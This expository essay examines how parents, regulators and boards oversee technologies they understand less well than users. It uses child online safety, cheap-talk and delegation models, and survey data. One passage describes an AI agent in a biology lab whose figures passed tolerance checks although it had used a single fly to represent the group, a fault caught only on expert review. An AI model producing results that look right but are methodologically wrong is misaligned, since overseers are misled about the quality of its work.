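# Oversight by people who understand a technology less than its users

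## Who oversees, who uses, and what each may not know

Oversight means supervising people, an organisation or a machine with the authority to step in. Parents oversee their children, regulators oversee the industries a legislature assigns to them, and a company's board oversees its managers. When they oversee a technology, they often understand it less well than the people who use or build it. A father may never have opened the app his daughter spends her evenings on. A regulator's staff may write rules for software they have never seen from the inside, and a director can sit on the board of an AI company without being able to read its code. They supervise anyway, and neither parents nor directors have to pass a test of technical knowledge first.

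This kind of oversight usually involves an overseer, a user, and a provider, the company that builds or runs the technology. A parent supervises the user, while a regulator supervises the provider and seldom meets users. A board supervises the provider from within and gets much of its information from the managers it supervises.

Parents are in the weakest position to find things out, because much of what they can see of a child's use comes through tools that the provider designed. Regulators can demand more information. According to *Social media age restrictions*, by Australia's online safety regulator, eSafety, the regulator sent compulsory information notices to ten platforms before it published a compliance report in March 2026. A board can demand papers from its managers, but someone has to think to ask for them or send them. Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator, recommends that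 online services report their assessments of risk to children to an internal governance body. In a small firm, that can be one senior manager, according to Ofcom's *Protection of children duties under the Online Safety Act* (2026).

Some writers use "oversight" for only part of this work. Manheim and Homewood (2025), in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, distinguish it from control. Control acts before or during operation to prevent failures, while oversight works afterwards, or at the level of policy, to detect and correct them. The paper cites research on company boards by Cullen and Brennan, who concluded that directors cannot control, monitor and oversee a company all at once. The distinction is useful, but the everyday sense of "oversight" covers both, as when a parent sets a time limit on Monday and reads the activity report on Friday.

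Even before software, people had to supervise things they did not understand. In *Professional as agent*, Sharma (1997) argued that a firm's relationship with the professionals it hires for knowledge-intensive tasks differs intrinsically from an owner's relationship with a manager. Economists and political scientists have also built formal models of delegation to someone better informed.

### Four kinds of knowledge

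An overseer can understand a technology less than its users do in at least four ways, and any one of these can occur without the others. Suppose a 13-year-old girl has a video app like TikTok on her phone. Her feed is filled by a recommender system, software that picks each video based on what she has watched before. Her father has the authority to take the phone away but has never used the app.

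*Fluency* is skill in operating a technology and knowledge of its features. The daughter is more fluent than her father. She can dismiss a time warning without looking at it and knows which messages disappear, while he would have to search for the menu.

*Awareness* is knowledge of what a particular user or provider is doing. She knows what she watched at midnight, and he knows that the phone was in her bedroom and that she was tired at breakfast. The company can log when each account is active, but it can't tell that she has an exam on Thursday. She may have an account that he has never heard of. Researchers at the University of Newcastle in Australia followed 408 adolescents aged 12 to 17 through the start of the country's age limit for social media. About 15 to 19 per cent reported using a fake account, and between 9 and 29 per cent had used somebody else's, according to Xinhua's *Australia's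 social media ban for under-16s shows limited early impact* (2026). The age limit had just given children a reason to hide their accounts, so these figures probably overstate how common the habit is elsewhere. Surveys that compare parents' answers with their children's give a better measure of how much parents miss.

*Technical knowledge* is knowledge of how the system works internally, such as what the recommender system responds to, which data the company stores, and what a setting changes on the server. The company's engineers have this knowledge, but the daughter mostly doesn't. Adults who see how fluently she uses the system can easily mistake that fluency for technical knowledge.

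*Judgement of harm* is the ability to tell which uses or designs are dangerous, and how dangerous they are. The father may be much better at this than she is. He might recognise that a flattering stranger is dangerous if he could find the message. The company may employ specialists who know more than either of them about how certain videos affect certain teenagers, but it may also have commercial reasons not to ask those specialists.

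The competence gap is how far an overseer falls short of users in fluency, awareness and technical knowledge. It excludes judgement of harm, because overseers are often better at that than users. That better judgement is the main reason to expect useful oversight from a parent who can't work the app.

### From choosing an aim to stepping in

Scholars of regulation commonly divide control into setting a standard, gathering information and changing behaviour. When overseers know less than the people they oversee, it helps to treat judging what the information means as a separate step, because a person can have a full report and still be unable to conclude anything from it. Oversight then consists of choosing an aim, observing, judging and intervening. In the case of the father and daughter, each step requires something different and can fail without it.

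| Step | What the father needs | Who already has it | How the step fails without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing an aim | Judgement of harm: which uses hurt her, and how badly | He has some of it; specialists have more | He caps her total hours, when the trouble is one kind of video late at night |
| Observing | Awareness of what she does, when and on which account; fluency to find where the app displays it | The daughter; the company, account by account | He reads a report on the account he knows about and misses the other |
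| Judging | Technical knowledge of why the feed repeats a theme; judgement of harm to see where it leads | The engineers have the first; he may have the second | He takes a run of fitness videos for a hobby while the feed drifts towards extreme dieting |
| Intervening | Fluency: which settings exist and what each one does | The daughter and the company | He sets a limit that she dismisses with a tap |

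The last row resembles a real dispute. TikTok applies a one-hour daily limit to users aged 13 to 17 by default. It also offers parents Family Pairing, which lets them set screen-time limits and receive activity reports, as Euronews reported in *TikTok's addictive design breaches EU law, Commission says* (2026). The European Commission, in *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach* (2026), judged the time limits too easy to dismiss. It thought the parental controls might not work because they "require additional time and skills from parents". It also faulted TikTok for disregarding, in its own risk assessment, how long minors spend on the app at night, a sign of trouble that parents would want to know about. These findings were preliminary, and TikTok called them "categorically false", as Daher (2026) noted in *TikTok to challenge “categorically false” DSA addictive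 design findings*.

In July 2026 the research institute Data & Society published a primer on AI agents, programs that take a goal from a user, plan the steps and carry them out with other software. The user of an agent becomes its overseer. Passi and Singh (2026), in *The Oversight Fallacy*, name four components of effective oversight: adequate knowledge of what the system can and cannot do, sufficient observation of what it does, meaningful control over its behaviour, and timely intervention when it fails. Intervention depends on the other three, because a pause button doesn't help a user who can't tell what the agent has done or when to press it.

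Passi and Singh's list only partly matches the four steps. They treat stepping in as two components, control (setting limits beforehand) and intervention (making corrections during or after the work). They have no separate component for choosing an aim, presumably because the user already chose one when giving the agent its task. For parents and regulators, choosing an aim is much of the difficulty.

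Passi and Singh also observed that the builders of agents tend to provide for intervention, and sometimes control, but neglect knowledge and observation. Adding a confirmation prompt is easier than designing a usable account of what the software did. Their fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory can show how oversight breaks down but not how often. Still, the Commission made a similar complaint about parental controls, that the provider supplied them but left parents to acquire the skill and find the time to use them.

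In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) argue that a person oversees a system effectively if and only if they have the power to change what happens (causal power), enough knowledge of the situation (epistemic access), command of their own actions and attention (self-control), and the wish to reduce the risk (fitting intentions). To meet the knowledge condition, the overseer has to know that a risk is present and which available action would reduce it, but can be ignorant of much else. The father doesn't need to understand recommender systems to meet this condition if he knows that the night-time feed is hurting his daughter and that charging the phone in the kitchen will stop it.

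The other conditions can fail even when the overseer knows enough. A fully informed overseer still can't stop a system if the stop button doesn't work. An overseer's intentions are harder to fix from outside. If a director's bonus depends on growth, a course in machine learning won't remove that conflict of interest. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), which adopts the same four conditions, acknowledges that designers may be unable to stop people with conflicting interests from overseeing badly.

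### Missing information and unreadable information

An overseer can fail to observe because it never receives the information, or fail to judge because it can't understand the information it receives. Both failures look the same from outside, because the overseer does nothing, but they need different remedies. Missing information can be addressed through disclosure, such as activity reports, compulsory notices or a right to inspect. An overseer that can't understand the information needs training, expert advice, a better summary, or a rule simple enough to apply without interpretation. More disclosure can make this second problem worse by giving the overseer more material it can't understand.

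Passi and Singh give an example of full disclosure that helps hardly anyone. Researchers asked Magentic-One, a system of five cooperating AI agents, which two US cities where presidents were born are farthest apart. The agents exchanged 90 messages to reach an answer, and a user who wanted to check their reasoning would have had to read a raw log of 7,230 words.

Besides length, a reviewer's lack of subject knowledge can be an obstacle. At the biology laboratory, an agent had to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and with it off. Its final figures fell within the accepted tolerance, but when the team reviewed the procedure, they found that the agent had used one fly to represent the whole group, and that this fly happened to move at close to the average speed. The lead researcher described the result as "numerically right but methodologically wrong". To see the fault in the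 records, a reviewer had to know that the laboratory computes a value for each fly before averaging. Adding reviewers without that knowledge would not have helped. Manheim and Homewood argue more generally that further review can catch a fallible reviewer's slips, but cannot make up for reviewers who lack the understanding to find that type of failure.

Knowledge of the subject can sometimes replace knowledge of the technology, though. For another task, in which the agent tracked the flies' legs, the same researcher checked the results quickly by plotting the movements of the left and right legs. These alternate when a fly walks, so one curve should rise as the other falls. If it didn't, he knew something had gone wrong, even if he didn't know where in the code. A parent can similarly check whether the girl sleeps and still sees her friends. Such checks can miss problems. An error in numbering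 the video frames could shift every label by one frame and leave the plot looking plausible, and a child can sleep and see her friends while something goes badly wrong on her phone.

A regulator can address missing information and missing expertise in the same case. For its TikTok investigation, the European Commission obtained the company's risk assessments and internal data, and interviewed experts in fields such as behavioural addiction who could help interpret them.

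### Three laws, and why child safety is a useful record

The US Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA) of 1998 applies to online services that are directed to children under 13 or that knowingly collect their personal information. These services must notify parents and get verifiable parental consent before collecting, using or disclosing that information. Under the UK Online Safety Act, services that children are likely to use must assess the risks of harm to children and take proportionate measures to protect them from harmful content. Australia's minimum-age law requires certain social media platforms to take reasonable steps to prevent people under 16 from having accounts.

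The 13-year-old with the video app is too old for COPPA but is covered by the British duties. In Australia, she has not been supposed to have an account since 10 December 2025. If she has one anyway, only the platform faces a penalty, not the girl or her father.

Each law makes a different party responsible for knowing. COPPA relies on parents to read and judge the notice, which tells them what data a company collects but not what their child watches. The British Act requires providers to study their own services, and most have to show Ofcom the resulting assessment only if Ofcom asks. The Australian law uses a proxy rule, which regulates something easy to check in place of the harm itself. Nobody has to decide whether a given account is bad for a particular 14-year-old, but somebody has to establish who is 14, and the regulator has to make a technical judgment about whether the platforms'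 methods for doing so work. Britain intends to add a similar limit, barring under-16s from certain social media from spring 2027, according to the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport's *Fact sheet* (2026).

Few other fields offer as much to study on oversight by the less informed. Its rules date back to April 2000, when the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, brought its COPPA rule into effect. The FTC amended the rule in 2013 and 2025, each time citing changes in technology or in how children go online, according to its *Children's Online Privacy Protection Rule* (2025). Several countries have tried different arrangements on many of the same platforms. Researchers and regulators have also measured results. For example, the share of Australian under-16s with an account fell from 52.4 to 42.1 per cent in the first months of the age limit, according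 to Xinhua's *Social media use among Australian under-16s falling since ban implemented* (2026).

The record on parents applies poorly to regulators and boards in one respect, because parents supervise children partly so that the children can later do without it. Australia's age limit has a similar aim, which is to give children more time to develop digital skills and resilience, according to eSafety's *Social Media Minimum Age Compliance update* (2026). A parent who lets a 15-year-old make a few mistakes may be overseeing well, but it would be odd to be as patient with a company because it is still learning.

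## Theory: how an overseer who knows less can still learn and decide

An overseer who can't inspect a technology can still question the people who run it, listen to complaints, or hire someone to explain it. All three mean relying on someone who knows more and may want something different. Theorists model this problem by assuming what each party knows and wants, then working out what each would do. Such a model can show that a method of oversight works if its assumptions are true, but for a father, a communications regulator or a board, those assumptions are often wrong in some important respect.

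### Patrols and alarms

The US Congress makes little visible effort to monitor federal agencies directly, but McCubbins and Schwartz (1984) argued in *Congressional Oversight Overlooked* that this doesn't mean it has lost control of them. They distinguished "police patrols", in which legislators inspect an agency's work themselves, from "fire alarms", in which legislators look into complaints from citizens and interest groups. A fire alarm is a third-party alarm, meaning a warning from outside the overseer's own staff.

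The argument depends on somebody outside the agency noticing when it goes wrong and being willing to report it. If that happens, alarms take legislators much less effort than patrols, because complainants find the problems for them. Alarms can also prevent misconduct, since an agency that expects complaints has a reason to behave. They clearly suit an overseer with a large competence gap. A father who hears from a teacher that his daughter falls asleep in class knows where to look, even if he has never opened the app.

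Complainants have interests of their own. Bawn (1994), in *Bureaucratic Accountability for Regulatory Decisions*, pointed out that they are by definition groups that the agency's decisions affect, so their reports are not necessarily credible. Cameron and Gordon (2021), in *Fire Alarms and Democratic Accountability*, draw on a model by Prendergast to describe one resulting bias. Students complain when a teaching assistant gives them an unexpectedly low grade, but not when the grade is unexpectedly high. An age check on a social media platform would probably produce the same pattern, with complaints from 17-year-olds it wrongly shut out but none from 14-year-olds it wrongly let in. A regulator that judged the check by users' complaints would conclude that it was too strict, however many 14-year-olds got through.

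Complainants can also object too often. On a US appeals court, a panel of three judges decides a case, and a dissent from a judge who shares the Supreme Court's views can alert the Court to a bad ruling. Cameron and Gordon report that in Beim, Hirsch and Kastellec's model of this arrangement, a dissenter with extreme views may object so often, over such small departures, that the Supreme Court stops paying attention.

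Cameron and Gordon model an election in which the challenger has an incentive to search the incumbent's record for failures. In their model, voters can learn a great deal from the challenger's warnings, but only if they can check them with almost no effort, because otherwise the incumbent can call them fake. Warnings about software are seldom that easy to check. A mother can send a regulator a screenshot of a disturbing video, but the screenshot doesn't show how many other children saw it or why the recommender system chose it.

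Some harms set off no alarm. If a feed deprives a million teenagers of twenty minutes of sleep a night, each family sees only its own tired child, though the company might find the pattern in its logs. So an overseer that relies on alarms still needs some patrols, at least for harms that are small for each person but large in total.

Outside scrutiny can also make people too cautious. *Selection and Oversight in the Public Sector*, which uses the Los Angeles police as its example, argues that officials under external monitoring can worry too much about being investigated. A platform with the same worry might remove harmless material, though its incentives differ from a police officer's.

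### When to believe someone who knows more

A complaint is only useful if the overseer can tell whether to believe it. In *Designing Bureaucratic Accountability*, Lupia and McCubbins (1994) observed that a legislator can learn what an agency is doing by monitoring it directly, asking it, or asking an informed third party. Monitoring takes time and loses some of the benefit of delegating to specialists. The agency may not want to share what it knows, and the third party may have his own reasons to mislead her.

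Lupia and McCubbins's *Who Controls?* (1994) works through the model with examples. An expert proposes a new policy, and a legislator either accepts it or keeps the existing one. She knows what the existing policy does but is unsure what the proposal would do. Before she decides, an informant tells her whether the proposal would be better for her. He knows the answer but can lie. She can still learn something if he shares her interests, if someone has taken a costly action, if lying carries a penalty, or if someone may check what he says.

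In the simplest case, the overseer is certain that the informant wants the same outcomes as she does, and she can treat what he says as true. If she is certain that he wants different outcomes, she should treat his statement as uninformative, whether or not it is true.

The overseer can learn how much is at stake from what an agent will pay to make a proposal. If an agent pays $100 to make one, the change must be worth at least $100 to the agent. She can infer that the proposal isn't trivial, but she still doesn't know whether it would help her.

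A penalty can rule out particular lies. Suppose the expert has proposed either X, which would hurt the legislator, or Y, which would help her. The informant gets $11 if she rejects the proposal, $19 if she accepts X and $24 if she accepts Y. He wants her to accept either one, so without a penalty he would always call the proposal good and she would learn nothing. With a $10 penalty for lying, he won't call X good, because the lie would gain him only $8. So when he calls the proposal good, she knows it is Y. If Y were the harmful proposal, the same penalty wouldn't deter him, because a lie about Y would gain him $13.

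The possibility of checking makes lies less useful and determines how often a liar is penalised. Under the rule in the appendix to *Who Controls?*, lying can be profitable only if the gain exceeds the penalty multiplied by the chance that someone reveals the truth. Suppose a platform would gain $10 million by telling a regulator that a harmful feature is safe, and the regulator catches 5 per cent of such lies. A $100 million fine has an expected cost of only $5 million, so the lie is still profitable. The fine would have to exceed $200 million to change that, because 5 per cent of $200 million is $10 million.

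That figure assumes that the company keeps its gain even when the regulator catches it. If the regulator also takes the gain back, the company keeps it only 95 per cent of the time, and any fine above $190 million is enough. Better detection lowers the necessary fine much more. If the regulator caught half of all such lies, a fine just over $20 million would be enough. If a company can pay only $50 million, a larger fine doesn't deter it any further, so the regulator would have to catch more than 20 per cent of its lies to deter it.

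Lupia and McCubbins concluded, optimistically, that delegating to an expert can leave a legislator worse off only if three conditions all hold: the expert knows more than she does and wants something different, the legislator can neither choose a better expert nor practically become one, and she can neither find nor create any of the four conditions for learning.

But the legislator in the model knows what will happen if she changes nothing, and overseers of technology often don't. Bawn doubted that even members of Congress know this. She thought legislators were more likely to be unsure about the consequences of current policy than about what interest groups wanted. A father considering a time limit doesn't know how the lack of one is affecting his daughter, so leaving things alone is also risky.

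Bawn also questioned the model's assumptions about the parties' preferences. In Lupia and McCubbins's illustration, the informants' preferences lie between those of Congress and the agency. Bawn argued that in real regulation, interest groups are usually more extreme than either, because legislators and agencies have to balance competing groups. How much an overseer can learn depends on how these preferences compare, so the model's predictions are only as reliable as its assumptions about them.

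Learning is also of little use without the power to act on it. Lupia and McCubbins compared ordinary legislators in three countries and judged Americans best placed, the British worst and the Japanese in between. The United States has two strong chambers and a separately elected president, all with reasons to check one another's statements, while British party leaders control whether their members can stand for election. The comparison ranks institutions by how well they fit the model and doesn't measure whether American legislators catch more mistakes.

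### How much an interested adviser can convey

Lupia and McCubbins's legislator needs only a yes-or-no answer. Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, asked how much detail an adviser will convey when the adviser's interests differ somewhat from the listener's. They modeled what economists call cheap talk, in which the adviser can lie without penalty and nobody can check the adviser's claims.

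Suppose a regulator has to decide how freely a platform may use a new feature, on a scale from 0 (forbid it) to 1 (leave it alone). The right level depends on how dangerous the feature is. The platform knows the right level, while the regulator knows only that every value from 0 to 1 is equally likely. The regulator wants to choose the right level. The platform always wants 0.1 more freedom than that, and this difference is its bias. Each side's loss is the square of the distance between the chosen level and the level that side wants, so a miss of 0.2 is four times as bad as a miss of 0.1.

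The platform can't credibly report an exact number. If the right level is 0.5 and the regulator believes whatever it hears, the platform will say 0.6. If the regulator expects this and subtracts 0.1, the platform will say 0.7, and so on.

The platform will still report truthfully if it can say only whether the right level is "below 0.3" or "above 0.3". The regulator's best choice is the middle of the reported range, which is 0.15 for "below" and 0.65 for "above". If the right level is exactly 0.3, the platform wants 0.4, which is 0.25 away from both choices, so it has no preference between the two messages. If the right level is 0.29, the platform wants 0.39, which is closer to 0.15, so it truthfully says "below". If the right level is above 0.3, the platform wants a level closer to 0.65, so it truthfully says "above".

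The same reasoning gives the cut-off for any bias *b*. At the cut-off *t*, the platform's preferred level, *t* + *b*, must lie halfway between the regulator's two choices, *t*/2 and (1 + *t*)/2. Solving for *t* gives 1/2 − 2*b*, which is 0.3 when the bias is 0.1. When the bias reaches 0.25, the cut-off falls to 0, so the platform never reports "below". *On the Price of Transparency* (2023) confirms that beyond this point the regulator learns nothing.

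The platform can convey more when its bias is smaller. Each range has to be longer than the one before it by four times the bias. Three ranges are impossible at a bias of 0.1, because the second would be 0.4 longer than the first and the third 0.8 longer than the first, and these differences alone add up to more than the total length of 1. The maximum number of ranges is the largest whole number *N* for which 2*bN*(*N* − 1) is less than 1, where *b* is the bias. This condition follows from the formulas in *Truthful AI Advisors* (2026).

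| Platform's bias | Most messages it can credibly use | Regulator's average loss after listening | Regulator's average loss if the platform decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 7 | 0.003 | 0.0001 |
| 0.05 | 3 | 0.016 | 0.0025 |
| 0.1 | 2 | 0.031 | 0.01 |
| 0.25 | 1 (conveys nothing) | 0.083 | 0.063 |
| 0.4 | 1 (conveys nothing) | 0.083 | 0.16 |

At a bias of 0.1, listening to the platform cuts the regulator's average loss from 0.083 to 0.031. But the last column shows that when the bias is below about 0.29, the regulator would do better to let the platform decide everything than to ask for advice and decide for itself. The platform's choice is always off by the bias, but it uses everything the platform knows. This argument for self-regulation depends on the regulator estimating the bias accurately. If the regulator thinks the bias is 0.1 and it is really 0.4, the loss from handing over the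 decision is sixteen times as large as expected.

*On the Price of Transparency* shows that, in a version of the game where the platform has to fix its reporting rule before it knows the facts, it chooses to tell the whole truth even though it is biased. At a bias of 0.1, its average loss falls from 0.041 to 0.01, because it no longer suffers from the regulator's ignorance. This is a reason to set the contents of a safety report before the company has seen its results. It works only if the regulator can tell that the company followed the rule.

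The model can also be too optimistic. *Cheap Talk* (Dean 2017) explains that the model always allows an outcome in which the adviser talks at random, the listener ignores every word, and neither can gain by changing only their own behavior. According to a 2024 MIT OpenCourseWare lecture, talk is no better than this babbling when whatever one side gains the other loses.

Knowing a little doesn't always help the listener, either. In *Cheap Talk With Two-Sided Private Information*, Moreno de Barreda (2010) gave the decision maker her own imperfect but unbiased source of information, and found that this can reduce how much the expert conveys. Training can still be useful, but experts may be less forthcoming with an overseer who has had it.

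The model also assumes that the adviser is purely self-interested, but some advisers have scruples. *Truthful AI Advisors* uses this difference to test large language models, the systems behind AI chatbots. If a language model uses many more distinct messages than the formula allows, it is revealing more than a purely self-interested adviser would in any such equilibrium.

### Rivals, and what silence means

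In cheap-talk models, a company can say anything, true or false. But sometimes a company can hide a test result and can't forge one. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* describes costless lying and the complete inability to lie as two extremes of a continuum. When a company can't lie at all, a sceptical overseer can learn a surprising amount from its silence.

Suppose five platforms have each measured how much harm a feature does to teenagers, with scores of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, where 5 is the worst. They may keep their scores secret but can't publish false ones. If all five stay silent, the regulator can only assume that each has the average score, 3. The platforms with scores of 1 and 2 would rather publish. The average of those still silent is then 4, so the platform with a score of 3 publishes too. The remaining two average 4.5, so the platform with a score of 4 also publishes. Only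 the worst platform is still silent, and the regulator can infer that its score is 5.

Milgrom and Roberts (1986), in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, examined when this kind of reasoning works. A decision maker who understands the parties' strategies and is well informed about the relevant variables and the parties' interests may be able to learn everything from just one of them. If she lacks that knowledge, adding a rival party is not generally enough. But if the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed, competition between them can reduce or even remove her need for prior knowledge, because each has a reason to reveal what the other would hide.

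In the platform example, the regulator knows that each company has a score. But an overseer with a large competence gap often doesn't know which measurements exist, so it can't notice that one is missing. The European Commission's complaint that TikTok's risk assessment disregarded how long minors use the app at night depended on someone realising that night-time use was worth asking about. A parent who has never heard of a recommender system won't find it suspicious that a company's leaflet doesn't mention one. A small company may also say nothing because it hasn't measured anything, and a regulator that treats every gap as an admission will punish it for that.

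Rivals would help most in this situation, since a rival who knows the subject can point out the missing fact, but only if the rival has it. A parents' group may oppose a platform on everything and still have no access to its logs. A competing platform may understand the problem and say nothing because it has the same one. And if the sides can misreport with little harm to themselves, their opposition no longer guarantees that the truth comes out. Vaccari (2023) notes that a decision maker can make the right choice by relying on two well-informed rivals when misreporting would hurt them more than it could help them, but that in many situations it wouldn't.

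### Choosing between experts

Rival parties usually bring their own experts, who contradict each other on matters the overseer can't judge. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, asked whether a novice in this position can have good reason to trust one expert over another. He assumed she can't become an expert before she has to decide, and considered five kinds of evidence she might use.

The overseer can listen to the experts' arguments. Many of their claims will be "esoteric", meaning that she has no way to tell whether they are true, so she can seldom follow an argument to its conclusion. She may still notice that one expert answers every objection while the other leaves some unanswered. Goldman accepts this as a sign of the first expert's greater expertise, though not a conclusive one. But a quick, polished performance, such as a well-coached witness is good at giving, can create the same impression.

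She can count how many other experts agree with each side, but agreement means little if the experts copy one another. Suppose an expert endorses a claim 80 per cent of the time when it is true and 20 per cent of the time when it is false. If the novice starts out undecided, that expert's support should make her 80 per cent confident. Support from a second expert who is equally reliable and reaches a view independently should raise her confidence to about 94 per cent. But if the second expert just repeats the first, or is equally likely to agree with the first whether the claim is true or false, her confidence should stay at 80 per cent. Goldman's example is a guru whose followers believe whatever the guru believes, so their agreement adds no evidence, however many of them there are.

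An overseer choosing between two experts can look at their credentials and at what other experts think of them. Goldman treats both as another form of agreement among experts, since established members of a field award credentials to people who have mastered the methods and facts they consider fundamental. Credentials don't help if the field is unsound. Goldman cites Robyn Dawes, who argued that the mental health profession has plenty of credentials but doubtful expertise.

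An overseer can ask who pays the experts and what they stand to gain. Goldman cites a study of published research on cancer drugs, which found unfavourable conclusions in 38 per cent of studies sponsored by nonprofits and 5 per cent of those sponsored by drug companies. Some of this gap could arise because companies choose to study their more promising drugs. Evidence about experts' interests is often the easiest for a novice to get, but it doesn't help when both experts have something to gain, or when a whole field shares a bias, for example because alarming results attract funding.

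Finally, she can check how often each expert has been right before, which Goldman thought might be the best evidence of all. He argued that she can do this even if she can't judge the experts' current answers, because some esoteric claims become easy to check later. Hardly anyone can work out whether there will be an eclipse in Santa Fe on a given day in 2130, but anyone there on that day can see whether the prediction was right. Similarly, a car owner who couldn't have named the fault can tell whether the mechanic's repair worked.

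Goldman admitted that novices only occasionally have such a track record, and that a juror can't leave the courtroom to look for one. Track records are even harder to establish in child safety, because a prediction that a feature will make teenagers anxious may take years to test, and the test needs similar teenagers who didn't have the feature. They are more useful for narrower claims, such as whether a filter blocks what its seller promised, which a parent can test in an afternoon.

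### Leaving the knowledge with the firm

An overseer may not need to learn what a company knows if it can give the company a reason to use that knowledge well. Legal economist Steven Shavell's *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984) compares safety rules with liability, which makes a firm pay for the harm it causes. A regulator that sets a rule has to know beforehand what each precaution costs and how much harm it would prevent, whereas liability leaves that calculation to the firm. Shavell argued that this favours liability when firms know more about their own risks than the regulator does.

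Suppose a platform could spend $3 million on a design change that would reduce the chance of a $50 million harm from 10 to 2 per cent. The change would prevent $4 million of expected harm, so it is worth making. If the platform has to pay for all the harm it causes, it will make the change, and the regulator does not need to know any of these figures.

Shavell also identified conditions that weaken liability. A firm may not have enough money to pay for the harm. If this platform could pay no more than $30 million, the $3 million change would reduce its expected payments by only $2.4 million, so it wouldn't make the change. Victims may also not sue successfully. If they win compensation only half the time, the platform's expected saving falls to $2 million. Lawsuits over social media's effects on children are difficult because the harm may develop slowly and have several causes. Courts also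 need some knowledge of their own, because a judge or jury has to decide what caused the harm even where a firm must pay regardless of fault. Where liability depends on whether the firm was careless, they also have to assess its precautions.

A regulator can require firms to plan against harm before it happens. In *Management-Based Regulation* (2003), Cary Coglianese and David Lazer studied laws, such as food safety rules, that make firms identify their own hazards, write plans to control them and follow those plans. A regulator could instead prescribe a particular technology, which suits industries whose firms are much alike, or limit the harm itself, if it can measure that harm. Coglianese and Lazer argued that required plans are most useful when firms differ widely and the regulator can't easily measure the results.

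Online services fit that description fairly well. A video app and a multiplayer game create different risks, and a regulator can't simply measure the distress that either causes. The child-protection duties in the British Online Safety Act follow this approach.

This approach can fail because a firm may write an excellent plan and ignore it, or write one that leaves out the problem that is most expensive to fix. The regulator therefore still needs enough technical knowledge to recognise a bad plan, though less than it would need to write one. It can also compare plans from different firms, which helps unless they have all copied the same template. If one video app's assessment covers night-time use and a similar app's doesn't, an official can ask why without knowing how either recommender system works.

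### Devices to test, and what would count as evidence

Overseers also use two simpler devices. One is a proxy rule, such as an age limit, which largely spares them from deciding whom to believe but treats different cases alike. Suppose an app harms 20 out of 100 children under 16 and benefits the other 80. If every child obeys an age limit, the limit does more good than harm only if the average harm to those 20 is more than four times the average benefit to the other 80. If half of the 20 evade the limit while the other 80 obey it, the harm has to be more than eight times the benefit. The overseer can leave the app's recommender system to the engineers but still has to judge harm to estimate these amounts.

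Hiring an expert closes part of the competence gap directly, but the overseer must then judge that expert and faces Goldman's difficulties again. However, the overseer can choose someone whose interests are close to its own, and Lupia and McCubbins's model and Crawford and Sobel's both imply that such a person will tell it more.

The models give reasons to expect some benefit from each of these devices, but they can't show how often the necessary conditions occur. The table lists observations that would support or undermine the case for each device.

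| Device | What would count for it | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Third-party alarms | Complaints lead overseers to serious problems that their own checks had missed | Serious harms come to light that nobody had complained about, or trivial complaints crowd out the rest |
| Opposed experts | Judges without expertise reach the right answer more often after hearing both sides than after hearing one | Judges favour the better speaker, or both sides leave out the decisive fact |
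| Liability | Firms make costly safety improvements when the risk of lawsuits rises, before any rule requires them | Firms know about a harm, expect to escape paying for it and carry on |
| Required plans | Firms that have to plan cause less harm than similar firms that don't | Firms submit complete plans and the harm continues unchanged |
| Proxy rules | Harm falls among people the rule covers, compared with similar people just outside it | People obey the rule and the harm stays the same, or those most at risk evade it |
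| Hired expertise | Overseers with technical staff find faults that comparable overseers miss | The experts defer to the firms they examine, or the overseers ignore their advice |

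## Surveys: how much less parents know than their children think or do

The theory doesn't specify how large the gap between overseer and overseen is. Surveys measure it most directly for parents and children, but they measure some kinds of knowledge much better than others. They measure awareness best, because a researcher can ask a child and a parent the same question about the child. They mostly measure fluency by asking people to rate themselves. Judgement of harm is the hardest to survey, since few questions about it have an agreed right answer.

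### What a 13-point difference leaves out

In autumn 2025 the Pew Research Center, a US polling organisation, surveyed 1,458 teenagers aged 13 to 17 and their parents about AI chatbots. Sixty-four per cent of the teenagers said they used chatbots, while 51 per cent of the parents said their teenager did. Another 18 per cent of the parents said their teenager did not, and about three in ten were unsure (McClain, Anderson and colleagues, 2026, *What parents say about their teen’s AI use*).

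The 13-point difference between the totals doesn't show how many parents are wrong, because the totals don't match parents with their own teenagers. In 100 families that fit Pew's figures, 64 teenagers would use chatbots, while 51 parents would say their teenager does, 18 would say no and 31 would be unsure. Every parent who gave a definite answer could be right, in which case the unsure parents would have 13 users and 18 non-users among their children. But with the same totals, 36 of the 51 parents who said yes could have teenagers who never use chatbots, and all 18 who said no could have teenagers who do, so 54 of the 100 parents would be wrong.

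Mistakes in opposite directions cancel out in the totals. If ten of the unsure parents had wrongly said yes, the difference would have shrunk to 3 points, although more parents would have been wrong. The totals also hide the distinction between unsure and mistaken parents, which matters because an unsure parent has a reason to ask.

Researchers can avoid this problem by matching each child's answers with those of the child's own parent and counting how often the two disagree. Pew surveyed teenagers together with their parents, so its data would allow this, but the 13-point figure doesn't use the pairing. *Understanding Parents' Desires in Moderating Children's Interactions with GenAI Chatbots* (Driscoll, Chen and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey by the US non-profit Common Sense Media in which 64 per cent of parents did not know that their teenager had used generative AI. The wording suggests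 that this figure covers only parents whose teenagers had used it. If so, it is compatible with Pew's totals, which allow the share of such parents who did not know to be anywhere from 20 to 77 per cent.

EU Kids Online, a European research network, collected a larger set of matched answers in 2010, when it interviewed 25,142 internet users aged 9 to 16 in 25 countries and one parent of each. The interviews took place at home, so the children answered sensitive questions on their own, where a parent couldn't overhear. The table gives results from *Risks and safety on the internet* (Livingstone, Haddon and colleagues, 2011). The last column, calculated from the first, shows how often a parent who knew nothing and always answered "no" would be right.

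| What happened online | Children who said it had happened to them | Parents of those children who said it had not | How often "no" would be right for all children |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saw sexual images | 14% | 40% | 86% |
| Received nasty or hurtful messages | 6% | 56% | 94% |
| Received sexual messages (ages 11 to 16) | 15% | 52% | 85% |
| Met an online contact in person | 9% | 61% | 91% |

Most parents can be right about their own child even if parents are poor at noticing trouble, because most children haven't had any. In the same survey, 73 per cent of parents thought it unlikely that anything online would bother their child in the next six months. That was a reasonable forecast for children in general, since only 12 per cent of the children said that something online had bothered or upset them. But oversight matters most in the families where something has happened, and about half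 of the parents in those families gave the wrong answer.

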